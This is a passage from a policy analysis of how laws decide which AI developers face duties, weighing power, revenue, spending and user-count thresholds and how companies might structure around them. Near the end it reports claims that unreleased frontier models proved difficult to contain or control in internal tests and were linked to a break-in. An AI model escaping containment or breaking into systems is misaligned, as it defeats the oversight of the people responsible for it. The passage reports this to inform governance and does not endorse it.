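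| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 289 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 140 kW | 8 years | 79 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable below around 10 megawatts. One experimental classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, though the sample was very small. *How to Catch a GPU* also warns that someone who deliberately concealed a site might hide 10,000 H100s or more.

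These limits suit the state threshold fairly well, since a site too small to see would need most of a year or longer to train a model with 10^26 operations. They suit the EU's threshold of 10^25 less well, because 1,000 H100s could reach it in under ten months in a building that looks like a supermarket. About 400 of the newer GB200s could do the same work with less than a megawatt.

The second premise is true of construction. Large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data cited in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). New power supplies take longer. Abreu gives an average of five years to connect a new power plant and about a decade for a major transmission line.

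Slow construction gives a regulator warning of a new site, but not of a new training run at an existing one. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic rented all of it. An owner can also replace H100s with GB200s and get about 1.7 times the computing power without asking the utility for more electricity.

The third premise depends on where the site gets its power. A utility has good reason to measure power accurately because it bills for what it measures. But AI data centers typically average only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so a regulator who looked only at average consumption would underestimate how much equipment is inside. Abreu also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that operators generally don't tell utilities what hardware they have, what kind of work it does or how heavily they use it.

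The fourth premise holds for most new sites, since a developer has to apply for permits and a grid connection well before it installs any chips. Plans do change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. The public may also learn of a project later than officials do. In Florida, a company negotiating for economic incentives can ask development agencies to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), also known as SB 484, stops agencies from extending that period for data centers, though they can still do so for other businesses.

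The argument is strongest for a new site of more than about 10 megawatts. A regulator can locate such a site and question its owner, but does not yet know which model or developer is involved.

### Staying below a megawatt threshold

The obvious way to avoid a power trigger is to divide the load. Whether this works depends on what the law adds together.

Florida's law counts the load at a single location and leaves out load "aggregated across multiple locations owned by the same customer". A company with two 40-megawatt data centers ten miles apart is therefore below the state's 50-megawatt threshold at both. The law forbids a customer to split the load at one location into smaller connections to avoid the threshold, but it doesn't define "location". Commentary from FSU College of Law suggests that the distinction between one location and several may matter to lawyers structuring projects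 with several companies, buildings, parcels of land or phases.

A U.S. House bill, the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (H.R. 8241), instead adds together the power demand of all of an owner's facilities within one utility's area and applies if the total is above 50 megawatts. If the two 40-megawatt sites shared a utility area, they would count as one 80-megawatt data center. The bill, which Representative Paul Tonko introduced in April, also lets FERC add criteria, including rules against circumvention.

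Senator Markey's discussion draft in the U.S. Senate groups facilities in the same way, but only its part on environmental impacts lets the Federal Communications Commission add rules against circumvention. The part on electricity defines data centers separately, with the same 50-megawatt threshold but no such clause. A company that found a loophole in the electricity rules could therefore keep using it until Congress amended them, even if the Commission had closed the same loophole for environmental certificates.

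Both bills also have gaps. A company could put its second site in a neighboring utility's area, or have a sister company own it. Neither definition specifies whether affiliated companies are the "same owner". Florida's law presumes that anyone with 25 percent of a company's votes or profits controls it, but uses this test only to identify companies that foreign governments control. Federal legislators could borrow the test to define "same owner".

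Ownership may be the wrong basis for grouping sites in a law about AI. Suppose a developer rents five 40-megawatt sites from five landlords and trains one model across all of them, as decentralized training may increasingly allow. The developer is using 200 megawatts, but no owner has more than 40. Florida's rule and both bills would not cover this arrangement; only a rule that added up each *user's* power would. Epoch AI generally counts buildings within 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. That method would help with a campus but not with sites in different states.

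Colocation centers, where many customers keep their own servers in a building that someone else runs, raise the reverse problem. If a law applied a 50-megawatt threshold to each customer separately, ten tenants using 6 megawatts each would all fall far below it. To prevent this, Florida's definition covers every customer with a colocation agreement at a location that reaches the threshold as a whole. The rule makes sense for grid costs, since the power line has to carry all 60 megawatts. If the same rule triggered AI safety duties, they would apply even to a tenant that only stores medical records.

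A data center that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records, but the government may still have records of it. In the United States, a data center with gas turbines needs an air quality permit, and Epoch AI finds that the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The industry tracker Cleanview has found permits for more than 8.8 gigawatts of engines and turbines from Caterpillar and its Solar Turbines business alone. Whether a law covers a site that generates its own power depends on how the law is written. Florida's electricity rules apply to utility customers, so they probably don't cover a site with no utility connection, but the state's water rules apply to any data center location with an expected peak of 50 megawatts, whatever the source of the power.

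A company could also build just under the threshold, which would lengthen training very little. At 49 megawatts, a site full of H100s would still reach 10^26 operations in about 83 days. A threshold low enough to make such a run impractical would have to be a few megawatts at most, and would cover many ordinary data centers.

Finally, a company can build abroad. The fifth-largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list, with 473 megawatts, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Companies have many reasons to build there, but a US law on facilities would not apply to the site. A model trained in Malaysia can still be sold in California, and California's law would cover its developer because training compute counts wherever the training happens.

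### The burden of reporting

The number of sites that must report depends heavily on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first figure is probably too low, since it omits many private and Chinese sites. Even so, a regulator could track the sites above 10 megawatts with a modest staff. The smaller sites would produce perhaps twenty times as many reports, nearly all of them irrelevant to frontier AI.

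The cost of filling in a form is trivial for a large site. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so one with 10 megawatts costs around $380 million. At the same rate, a site at the EU's reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts costs about $19 million. A site that small may have only a few technicians, who may not have all the figures. For example, the EU asks for water use, but Abreu cites a 2021 paper that found fewer than a third of data center operators measured it.

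A report for AI purposes could leave out water and heat and instead list the type and number of chips, which the chips' owner can find on its invoices. Reporting what the chips are doing is much harder. In a colocation center, the tenants manage their own servers, and the building's operator may know only how much power each tenant uses. If the operator asked what they were running, they might refuse to say for commercial reasons or give an answer it couldn't check. A duty to report workloads would therefore have to fall on the tenants as well as the building's owner.

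## Company revenue and spending as triggers

A company's revenue doesn't depend on which data center it rents or how it divides its training runs, and the company already has to calculate the figure for its tax return and investors. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Other bills have used spending instead, which covers a rather different set of companies.

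### The $500 million line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The other three states use nearly the same wording. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, whether directly or through intermediaries.

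The laws count revenue from any business in any country. A frontier developer whose corporate group sells $600 million of furniture a year is therefore a large frontier developer, even if its AI has never earned any revenue. The laws do not apply to a group that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its sales.

SB 53's findings mention the aim of not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must keep the revenue-based one focused on "well-resourced" developers. Revenue in these laws is therefore a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance, while training compute is the proxy for danger.

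Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also finds that only a few companies are covered, but says the number could rise rapidly by 2030. Inflation will increase the number slightly, because none of the laws adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for it. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth $372 million in today's money.

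### Duties above the line

| Duty of a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 | No |
| Include risk assessments in transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings | Yes | No | Yes | By January 2027 |
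| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay for an annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 | No |
| Maximum civil penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

The safety framework is the most important of these. It describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what the developer does if so, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. None of the laws sets a minimum standard of safety, so a developer with a vague framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

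The summaries of internal use cover risks from models that the public may never see. They are due every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state agency to agree to it.

Levi and colleagues emphasize that Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency section. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit shows whether the developer followed its framework and told the truth about it, but does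 not have to show whether the model is safe.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The state can charge a developer that fails to register $1,000 a day.

These penalties are small for a company of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million.

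### Bills based on training cost

A spending trigger depends on how much a company spends on its models, and a revenue trigger on how much its customers pay it. A company can therefore meet one trigger years before the other.

California's vetoed SB 1047 included a spending condition for each model, which the California State Assembly described as at least $100 million in computing power for training. The bill priced that compute at average cloud rates, so a developer could not have lowered the figure by owning its chips.

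The sponsors added the $100 million condition because critics expected cheaper computing to bring more and more models above 10^26 operations. As prices fall, a developer can use more computation before reaching a dollar limit. The condition would have had an effect from the start, because at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

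According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), New York's original RAISE Act applied to anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Anyone who trained an ordinary frontier model met the spending threshold automatically, because a model had to cost more than $100 million in compute to qualify as one. The threshold therefore made a difference only for distilled models, which counted as frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. A company that trained only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have been covered once it had trained seventeen.

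Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending, while Hunton describes it as a running total, which never goes down. Under Hunton's description, a company that spent $20 million a year on distilled models would pass the threshold in the sixth year. The same company would never reach the annual threshold in Michigan's HB 4668, a bill introduced in 2025 that combines thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million a year.

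### Why New York changed its test

New York replaced its spending test with California's revenue test during negotiations between Governor Hochul and the legislature. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that technology companies pressed for a weaker law while the bill's sponsors wanted a stronger one. California had just enacted SB 53, so its text was an obvious compromise. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), California's text replaced much of the original bill. KPMG describes the changes as an attempt to align the two laws, which spares developers from working out two different tests.

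The change of trigger was one of several that weakened the act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that its maximum fines were ten times higher.

The new test is weaker for some developers and stricter for others. The original act would have fully covered a developer that has no revenue and spends $200 million training one model, but that developer now has only the lighter duties. The original act would not have covered a developer with $600 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $70 million, but that developer now has all the duties.

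### The investor case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for revenue triggers since before California adopted one. It invests in AI start-ups, so it benefits if laws exempt them.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that training cost is hard to calculate when several companies contribute to a model. If one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, the second developer's cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. The second developer may also have no way of learning how much the first spent.

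They also give a real example, a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at both companies cost close to $1 billion. A clear definition of which costs count would remove most of this range. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only training compute, so neither would have included Meta's research budget.

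They also argue that a company can spend heavily and still be small. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the two, Appenzeller describes start-ups of about seven people, mostly with doctorates in computer science and no legal background. Some of the firm's start-ups have spent $100 million on training within their first twelve months. Companies usually start earning revenue later, when they have customers and probably a lawyer.

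The cost of compliance is a fairly weak objection to these triggers. A company that spends $100 million a year on training could spend $500,000 on compliance, which is half a percent of its training budget. Delay is a stronger objection, since Appenzeller describes the competition between start-ups as a foot race, and writing an impact report could take much of a seven-person team's time.

Appenzeller also doubts that larger models are more dangerous, because a small specialized model can be very good at one task. If this is right, it counts against compute and spending triggers, but it does not support revenue triggers, since revenue is even less directly tied to the model. The firm's case for revenue is about which companies can afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault would prefer laws on harmful uses of AI, with no exemption for small companies.

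The firm is also vague about the right threshold. In their article, Appenzeller and Perault mention a $550 billion cutoff from a federal competition bill and a $100 billion revenue threshold from a Texas proposal, and criticize Colorado's $5 million threshold as too low. OpenAI and Anthropic were far below $100 billion in 2025, so the Texas proposal would have exempted two of the leading developers. In the later conversation, Appenzeller accepts that most companies have enough staff to cope at around $500 million.

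a16z describes an exception, a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months, and says that California's law would treat it like Google. This is wrong because the law applies only to companies that train a frontier model, and because a run rate can exceed actual revenue. A run rate is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so if this company's sales had grown steadily from zero, it would have taken in only about $330 million over the 15 months.

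### The case for regulating companies

Another argument for basing the trigger on the company is unrelated to protecting start-ups. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to the largest developers as companies. Lawyers call this entity-based regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a flawed trigger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They know of no other technical property that would work better. They also reject a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities, partly because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

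Their next premise is that many of the risks come from how a company operates. A thief might steal the secret behind a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone.

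Frontier AI companies also change more slowly than their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators can track these companies more easily than changes in training methods.

Finally, they point to precedent in US law, and think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. US law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs one at a time, because a drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory.

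They conclude from these premises that the trigger should be a feature of the company. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Including planned spending would let the law apply before the company had spent the money. They also offer other versions, such as counting only spending on compute.

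The premise about how companies operate is persuasive, but it supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger. A law can impose such duties without using such a trigger. SB 53 depends partly on training compute, yet its safety frameworks cover security, governance and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this option a sensible intermediate step.

The case for a spending trigger depends mostly on whether spending identifies frontier developers better than training compute does. It probably does for the leaders, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train tends to spend the savings on more research. Spending is a less reliable indicator for companies that copy the leaders' methods at a fraction of the cost.

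Research spending is also hard to define. The sample law counts work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a person. A large technology company would have to decide whether its speech recognition team counts, and an outsider could not check the answer in the company's published accounts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a developer could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests of common control used in banking, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their reply seems right for a crude split, but their sample text does not mention affiliates, so it would need a clause covering them, like the one in the state laws.

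Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with under-inclusion. If cheap models became able to help people make biological weapons, a trigger set at $1 billion would miss most of the developers whose models posed that risk. They reply that the leading companies would still pose special risks, so a law covering those companies would still be necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. Strict limits on who may own a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

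### Hard cases for a revenue line

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 it reportedly raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so the company would be below the $500 million revenue threshold even if it trained a frontier model.

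The company would not have to produce even a transparency report until it released a model. It would not have to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, even though it might use its models only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the company once it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

Suppose a laboratory with no earlier sales releases its first model in March 2027 and takes in $700 million by December. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, so it needs no safety framework for the first ten months that customers are using the model. Illinois then gives it another 90 days, until March 31, to hire an auditor.

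DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. If Liang controls both, they are affiliates, and the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total. But the laws don't define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether the fund's revenue would include its trading gains or only its fees.

DeepSeek's best-known models fall below the states' compute threshold, so the question does not arise for them. According to its December 2024 technical report, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research.

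MiniMax, another Chinese developer, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus reports revenue of about $53 million and research spending of about $180 million for the first nine months of 2025. The company was well below both the states' revenue threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. It might have exceeded Michigan's threshold of $100 million a year, depending on how much of its research spending went on training compute.

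**State backing.** A government grant may not count as revenue, so a developer funded by subsidies could stay below the revenue threshold for years. A state-owned developer, however, is arguably under common control with everything else the government owns. Read literally, the affiliate rule might then add a state oil company's sales to the developer's revenue, though an American court seems very unlikely to read it that way.

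American accounting rules generally treat donations to a nonprofit as revenue. A nonprofit laboratory that received $600 million in gifts could therefore exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, while a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors would fall below it. A large private university takes in far more than the threshold each year from tuition, hospitals and grants.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an academic research exemption that the other three laws lack. In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be any of various private bodies or another "nongovernmental organization", so those states' laws may not cover public universities anyway.

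xAI's parent company, SpaceX, takes in billions of dollars from rockets and satellite internet. That revenue would make xAI a large frontier developer even if Grok had no paying customers. This is the right result if the purpose is to find developers that can afford lawyers, since a small AI unit inside a rich company can usually draw on the parent's money.

### Measuring revenue

A listed company's revenue is better supported than any estimate of training compute. The company publishes the figure, an outside auditor examines it, and executives can go to prison for falsifying it.

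Many AI developers are private companies, which usually do not publish accounts. The New York and Illinois statutes require registration statements to give a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its revenue, though the agencies can ask for more. Only companies above the revenue threshold have to register, so a private developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will send the state nothing to check.

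Most large developers are so far above $500 million that the details make no difference. Near the line, several could:

- **Sales through a partner.** If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer's revenue could be $100 or $80.
- **Exchange rates.** A Chinese developer with revenue of 3.55 billion yuan has $507 million at 7.0 yuan to the dollar and $493 million at 7.2. The laws do not specify a rate.
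- **Accounting years.** A company whose financial year ends in June has to combine parts of two sets of accounts to get a figure for the calendar year.

Because the threshold uses the preceding year's figures, a developer knows on January 1, or can soon work out, whether the heavier duties apply for the next twelve months. However, the duties apply to a fast-growing laboratory only after a delay. A law could reduce this delay by also counting revenue so far in the current year, or by adding planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do.

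### Avoiding the line through corporate structure

Few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. A developer is more likely to let another company collect the money.

Licensing is the simplest way to separate a model's developer from most of the model's revenue. In the earlier example, company B trains a model and licenses it to company C, which sells it to the public. Suppose C takes in $1 billion a year from the model and pays B $100 million. B's revenue is below the $500 million threshold, and C, which exceeds it, has never trained a frontier model. If neither controls the other, no company has to publish a safety framework, although the model earns twice the threshold.

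C could also commission B to train the model. C might then have "initiated the training", but in California and New York it could still argue that only B used the necessary compute. Appenzeller expects large companies to attempt this kind of outsourcing more than small ones.

A spin-off could have a similar result. If a listed company gives its shareholders direct ownership of its AI laboratory, the same people own both companies. The two are probably not affiliates unless one shareholder, or a group acting together, controls both. Only the laboratory's own revenue would then count, and that may be close to zero.

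Two rich companies might each own half of a laboratory through a joint venture, and each could deny controlling it. A single investor could gain much of the same influence through a minority stake, a large loan and an exclusive contract to supply computing. The four laws do not define control or give a percentage. A presumption of control like the 25 percent one in Florida's data center law would settle many of these cases, but it might also cover ordinary investors who have no say in how a laboratory trains its models.

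New York and Illinois have a partial remedy. Their definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so an attorney general could argue that B and C are one developer and add up both their computation and their revenue. California's act has no such definition. New York and Illinois would also learn who owns a private laboratory from its registration statement, but a laboratory that arranges its ownership to stay below the threshold does not have to file one.

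## User counts as triggers

A chatbot can have a hundred million users who pay nothing, so its developer's revenue is a poor measure of how many people it affects. The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act both have criteria based on user numbers. California also used user numbers to decide which AI developers had to label their output, but it dropped that test in September 2026.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

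The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties start only after the European Commission designates the service, and a service that is neither a platform nor a search engine can't be designated, however many users it has.

ChatGPT's number was never really in doubt, because OpenAI publishes a figure for its web search feature. The feature had 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million the previous October, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Six months later it had 120.4 million.

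The delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) describes the question as whether a service that composes its own answers, instead of returning links, is a search engine. According to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026), the Commission was still considering this in April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users.

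On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the Digital Services Act's top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That is about fifteen months after OpenAI first reported a user count above the threshold. The search feature has kept growing, averaging 185.6 million users over the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

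OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements it shows.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users, since many conversations don't involve a web search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search. If they are wrong, the law could miss some of the harms it was written to address, because a chatbot can encourage a teenager's delusions without searching the web.

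### Business users in the AI Act

The AI Act's user criteria apply to a model, not a service. They matter when the Commission considers designating a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists seven criteria for that decision, and two of them concern users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume if the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

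Passing 10,000 business users gives the Commission a reason to designate a model for the top tier, but the Commission can choose not to. The developer doesn't have to notify anyone when its model passes that number.

Annex XIII's wording also makes its threshold of 10,000 business users easier to reach than it looks. A cloud company with that many business customers could arguably pass it on the day it began offering a model, even if nobody had tried the model. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, also sets a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only those that were active during the year.

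### California's 59-day threshold

When California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, it covered anyone who made a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a provider's main duties were to embed hidden data in images, video and audio to identify them as AI output, offer users a visible label, and run a free tool for checking whether its system had made a file. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

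The definition didn't require the million users to be Californians. It also covered text-only systems, but even one with 50 million users had nothing to label because, as TechInformed notes, the duties apply only to images, video and audio.

SB 1000 removed the threshold on September 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions. It no longer requires the visible label, but it still requires the hidden data and a free checking tool.

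The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, lists the change among "various minor adjustments" and doesn't explain it. But its examples suggest a reason. Students have used "nudification" apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, including 16 eighth-graders at one California middle school. The harm to those children doesn't depend on how many users the app has. The bill also lets a provider send users to someone else's checking tool, which should make the duty affordable for a small developer.

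California has kept a user threshold for a different group, made up of social media sites, search engines and similar platforms. From January 2027, these platforms must detect the hidden data and show it to their users. National Law Review put the threshold at more than two million unique monthly users as of August.

### Counting users

These laws define a user differently. California's former threshold included visitors, so opening the page was enough. Under the Digital Services Act, a person becomes an active user of a search engine by submitting a query and seeing results, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) would count people who send a model more than a set number of requests in a set period, but they leave both numbers open. A service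 with many occasional visitors and few regular users could be far above the threshold under California's definition and far below it under the study's.

Counting accounts is the easiest way to count users, because one account is usually one person. For people who don't log in, a company can count internet addresses. But someone who uses a phone, a laptop and an office computer may then appear as three people, while everyone in the office may appear as one. Annex XIII avoids the problem by mentioning only registered users. That leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account, and a developer could lower its count by no longer asking people to register.

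A user count is much less reliable when people reach a model through another company's product. Suppose 3 million Europeans use a developer's own chatbot, and the developer also sells access to a bank whose app has 4 million users. The developer's records show 3 million people and one business customer. Röttger and colleagues would have the bank report its users too, and the regulator would add up the reports. If half a million people use both apps, the total would be 7 million instead of the true 6.5 million. That overcount seems acceptable because the regulator would also be counting 3.5 million people whom the developer's records miss.

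**Automated agents.** Recital 77 of the Digital Services Act allows a company to leave bots out of its user count if it can do so without extra tracking of individuals. The drafters had in mind programs that copy websites. The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent that makes forty searches while planning someone's holiday, because the agent is a bot but the person who sent it will rely on the results. Leaving the agent out misses a real user, while counting every agent separately would record one customer running a thousand of them as a thousand users.

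**Downloaded models.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own computer, and nobody can count the users. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one person may download a model and never open it while another puts it in an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose collecting figures from companies that host such models for others and ignoring individuals who run them privately, who they say are too few to affect a threshold in the millions. That is reasonable if the concern is mass influence. California's labeling law avoids the need to count these users. From January 2027, it bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering ones that lack the hidden labels.

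User counts pose a further difficulty for the AI Act, which regulates individual models. A developer with 60 million users might spread them across three models, with 20 million on each, and replace all three within a year. Surveys wouldn't help much, because most people who use ChatGPT don't know which model is answering them.

Regulators depend on the companies' own figures, as they do for training compute. In its *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), the European Commission tells platforms and search engines to publish information on their average monthly users at least every six months. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons read the guidance as allowing platforms to comply without disclosing the actual number. OpenAI discloses its number but warns against using it for any other purpose.

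### Reach and catastrophic capability

User numbers are a sensible trigger for harms that grow with the audience. A chatbot that convinces one user in a thousand of a false claim about vaccines misleads 100 people if it has 100,000 users, and 100,000 people if it has 100 million. The model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. Röttger and colleagues give political bias, gender stereotypes and misinformation as examples of such harms, and think they are almost certainly happening already, in ordinary use by people who mean no harm.

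Even here, the total is a rough guide. It doesn't show how many users are children, so a companion app with 400,000 users, nearly all of them teenagers, would fall below every threshold in the millions. It also leaves out people affected by a model they don't use, such as patients whose hospital relies on it. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude this indirect exposure because otherwise every internet user would count as exposed to every major model.

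User counts don't measure catastrophic capability. One person could cause a catastrophe with a model that can give expert help in making a nerve agent, even if nobody else used the model that month. Röttger and colleagues accept that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and that a law based on reach would cover widely used models with weaker abilities. It would be more serious to miss a dangerous model because it has few users. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of software vulnerabilities while access was restricted to a group that can't have been anywhere near 45 million users.

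The number of users affects the risk of catastrophe once a model is capable of causing one. If one person in ten million would try to use a model for mass murder, a model with 100 million users has about ten such people, and a model with 200 vetted customers probably has none. A large user base is therefore a good reason for stronger safeguards on a dangerous model, but it doesn't help a regulator find out which models are dangerous.

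### Models with no public users

A model that only its developer uses has no public users. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November 24, Mills (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

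The sources are anonymous, and the people most worried about a model may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied in its published response that the models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic's said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is also evidence of harm outside the companies. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to unreleased models.

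Models used only inside a company are a useful test for any trigger. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets only its 4,000 employees use it. A compute trigger covers the model from the start of training. A revenue trigger covers the developer if it already sells something else, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The state laws' duties on internal use depend on both compute and revenue. A power trigger might lead an inspector to the building. A user count would reach only 4,000 even if it included employees, less than a ten-thousandth of the Digital Services Act's threshold. The developer might also run thousands of agents on the model, which presumably would not count as users.

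According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. If the companies did, a law based on user numbers would apply to their older, weaker models but not to their strongest ones. One option under discussion is to sell products in fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers general access to the model behind them. Whether those customers counted as users would depend on the product. A chemist who typed questions into the product would probably count, but a patient who took a drug the model had designed would not.

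## How well each trigger tracks catastrophic capability

The case for treating training compute as a sign of danger is that models that take more compute to train have greater general ability, and models with greater general ability can do more harm. The case for electrical power depends on the same reasoning, because a site's power matters mainly for the number of operations it makes possible. There is no comparable argument for revenue or user numbers.

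### From compute to general ability

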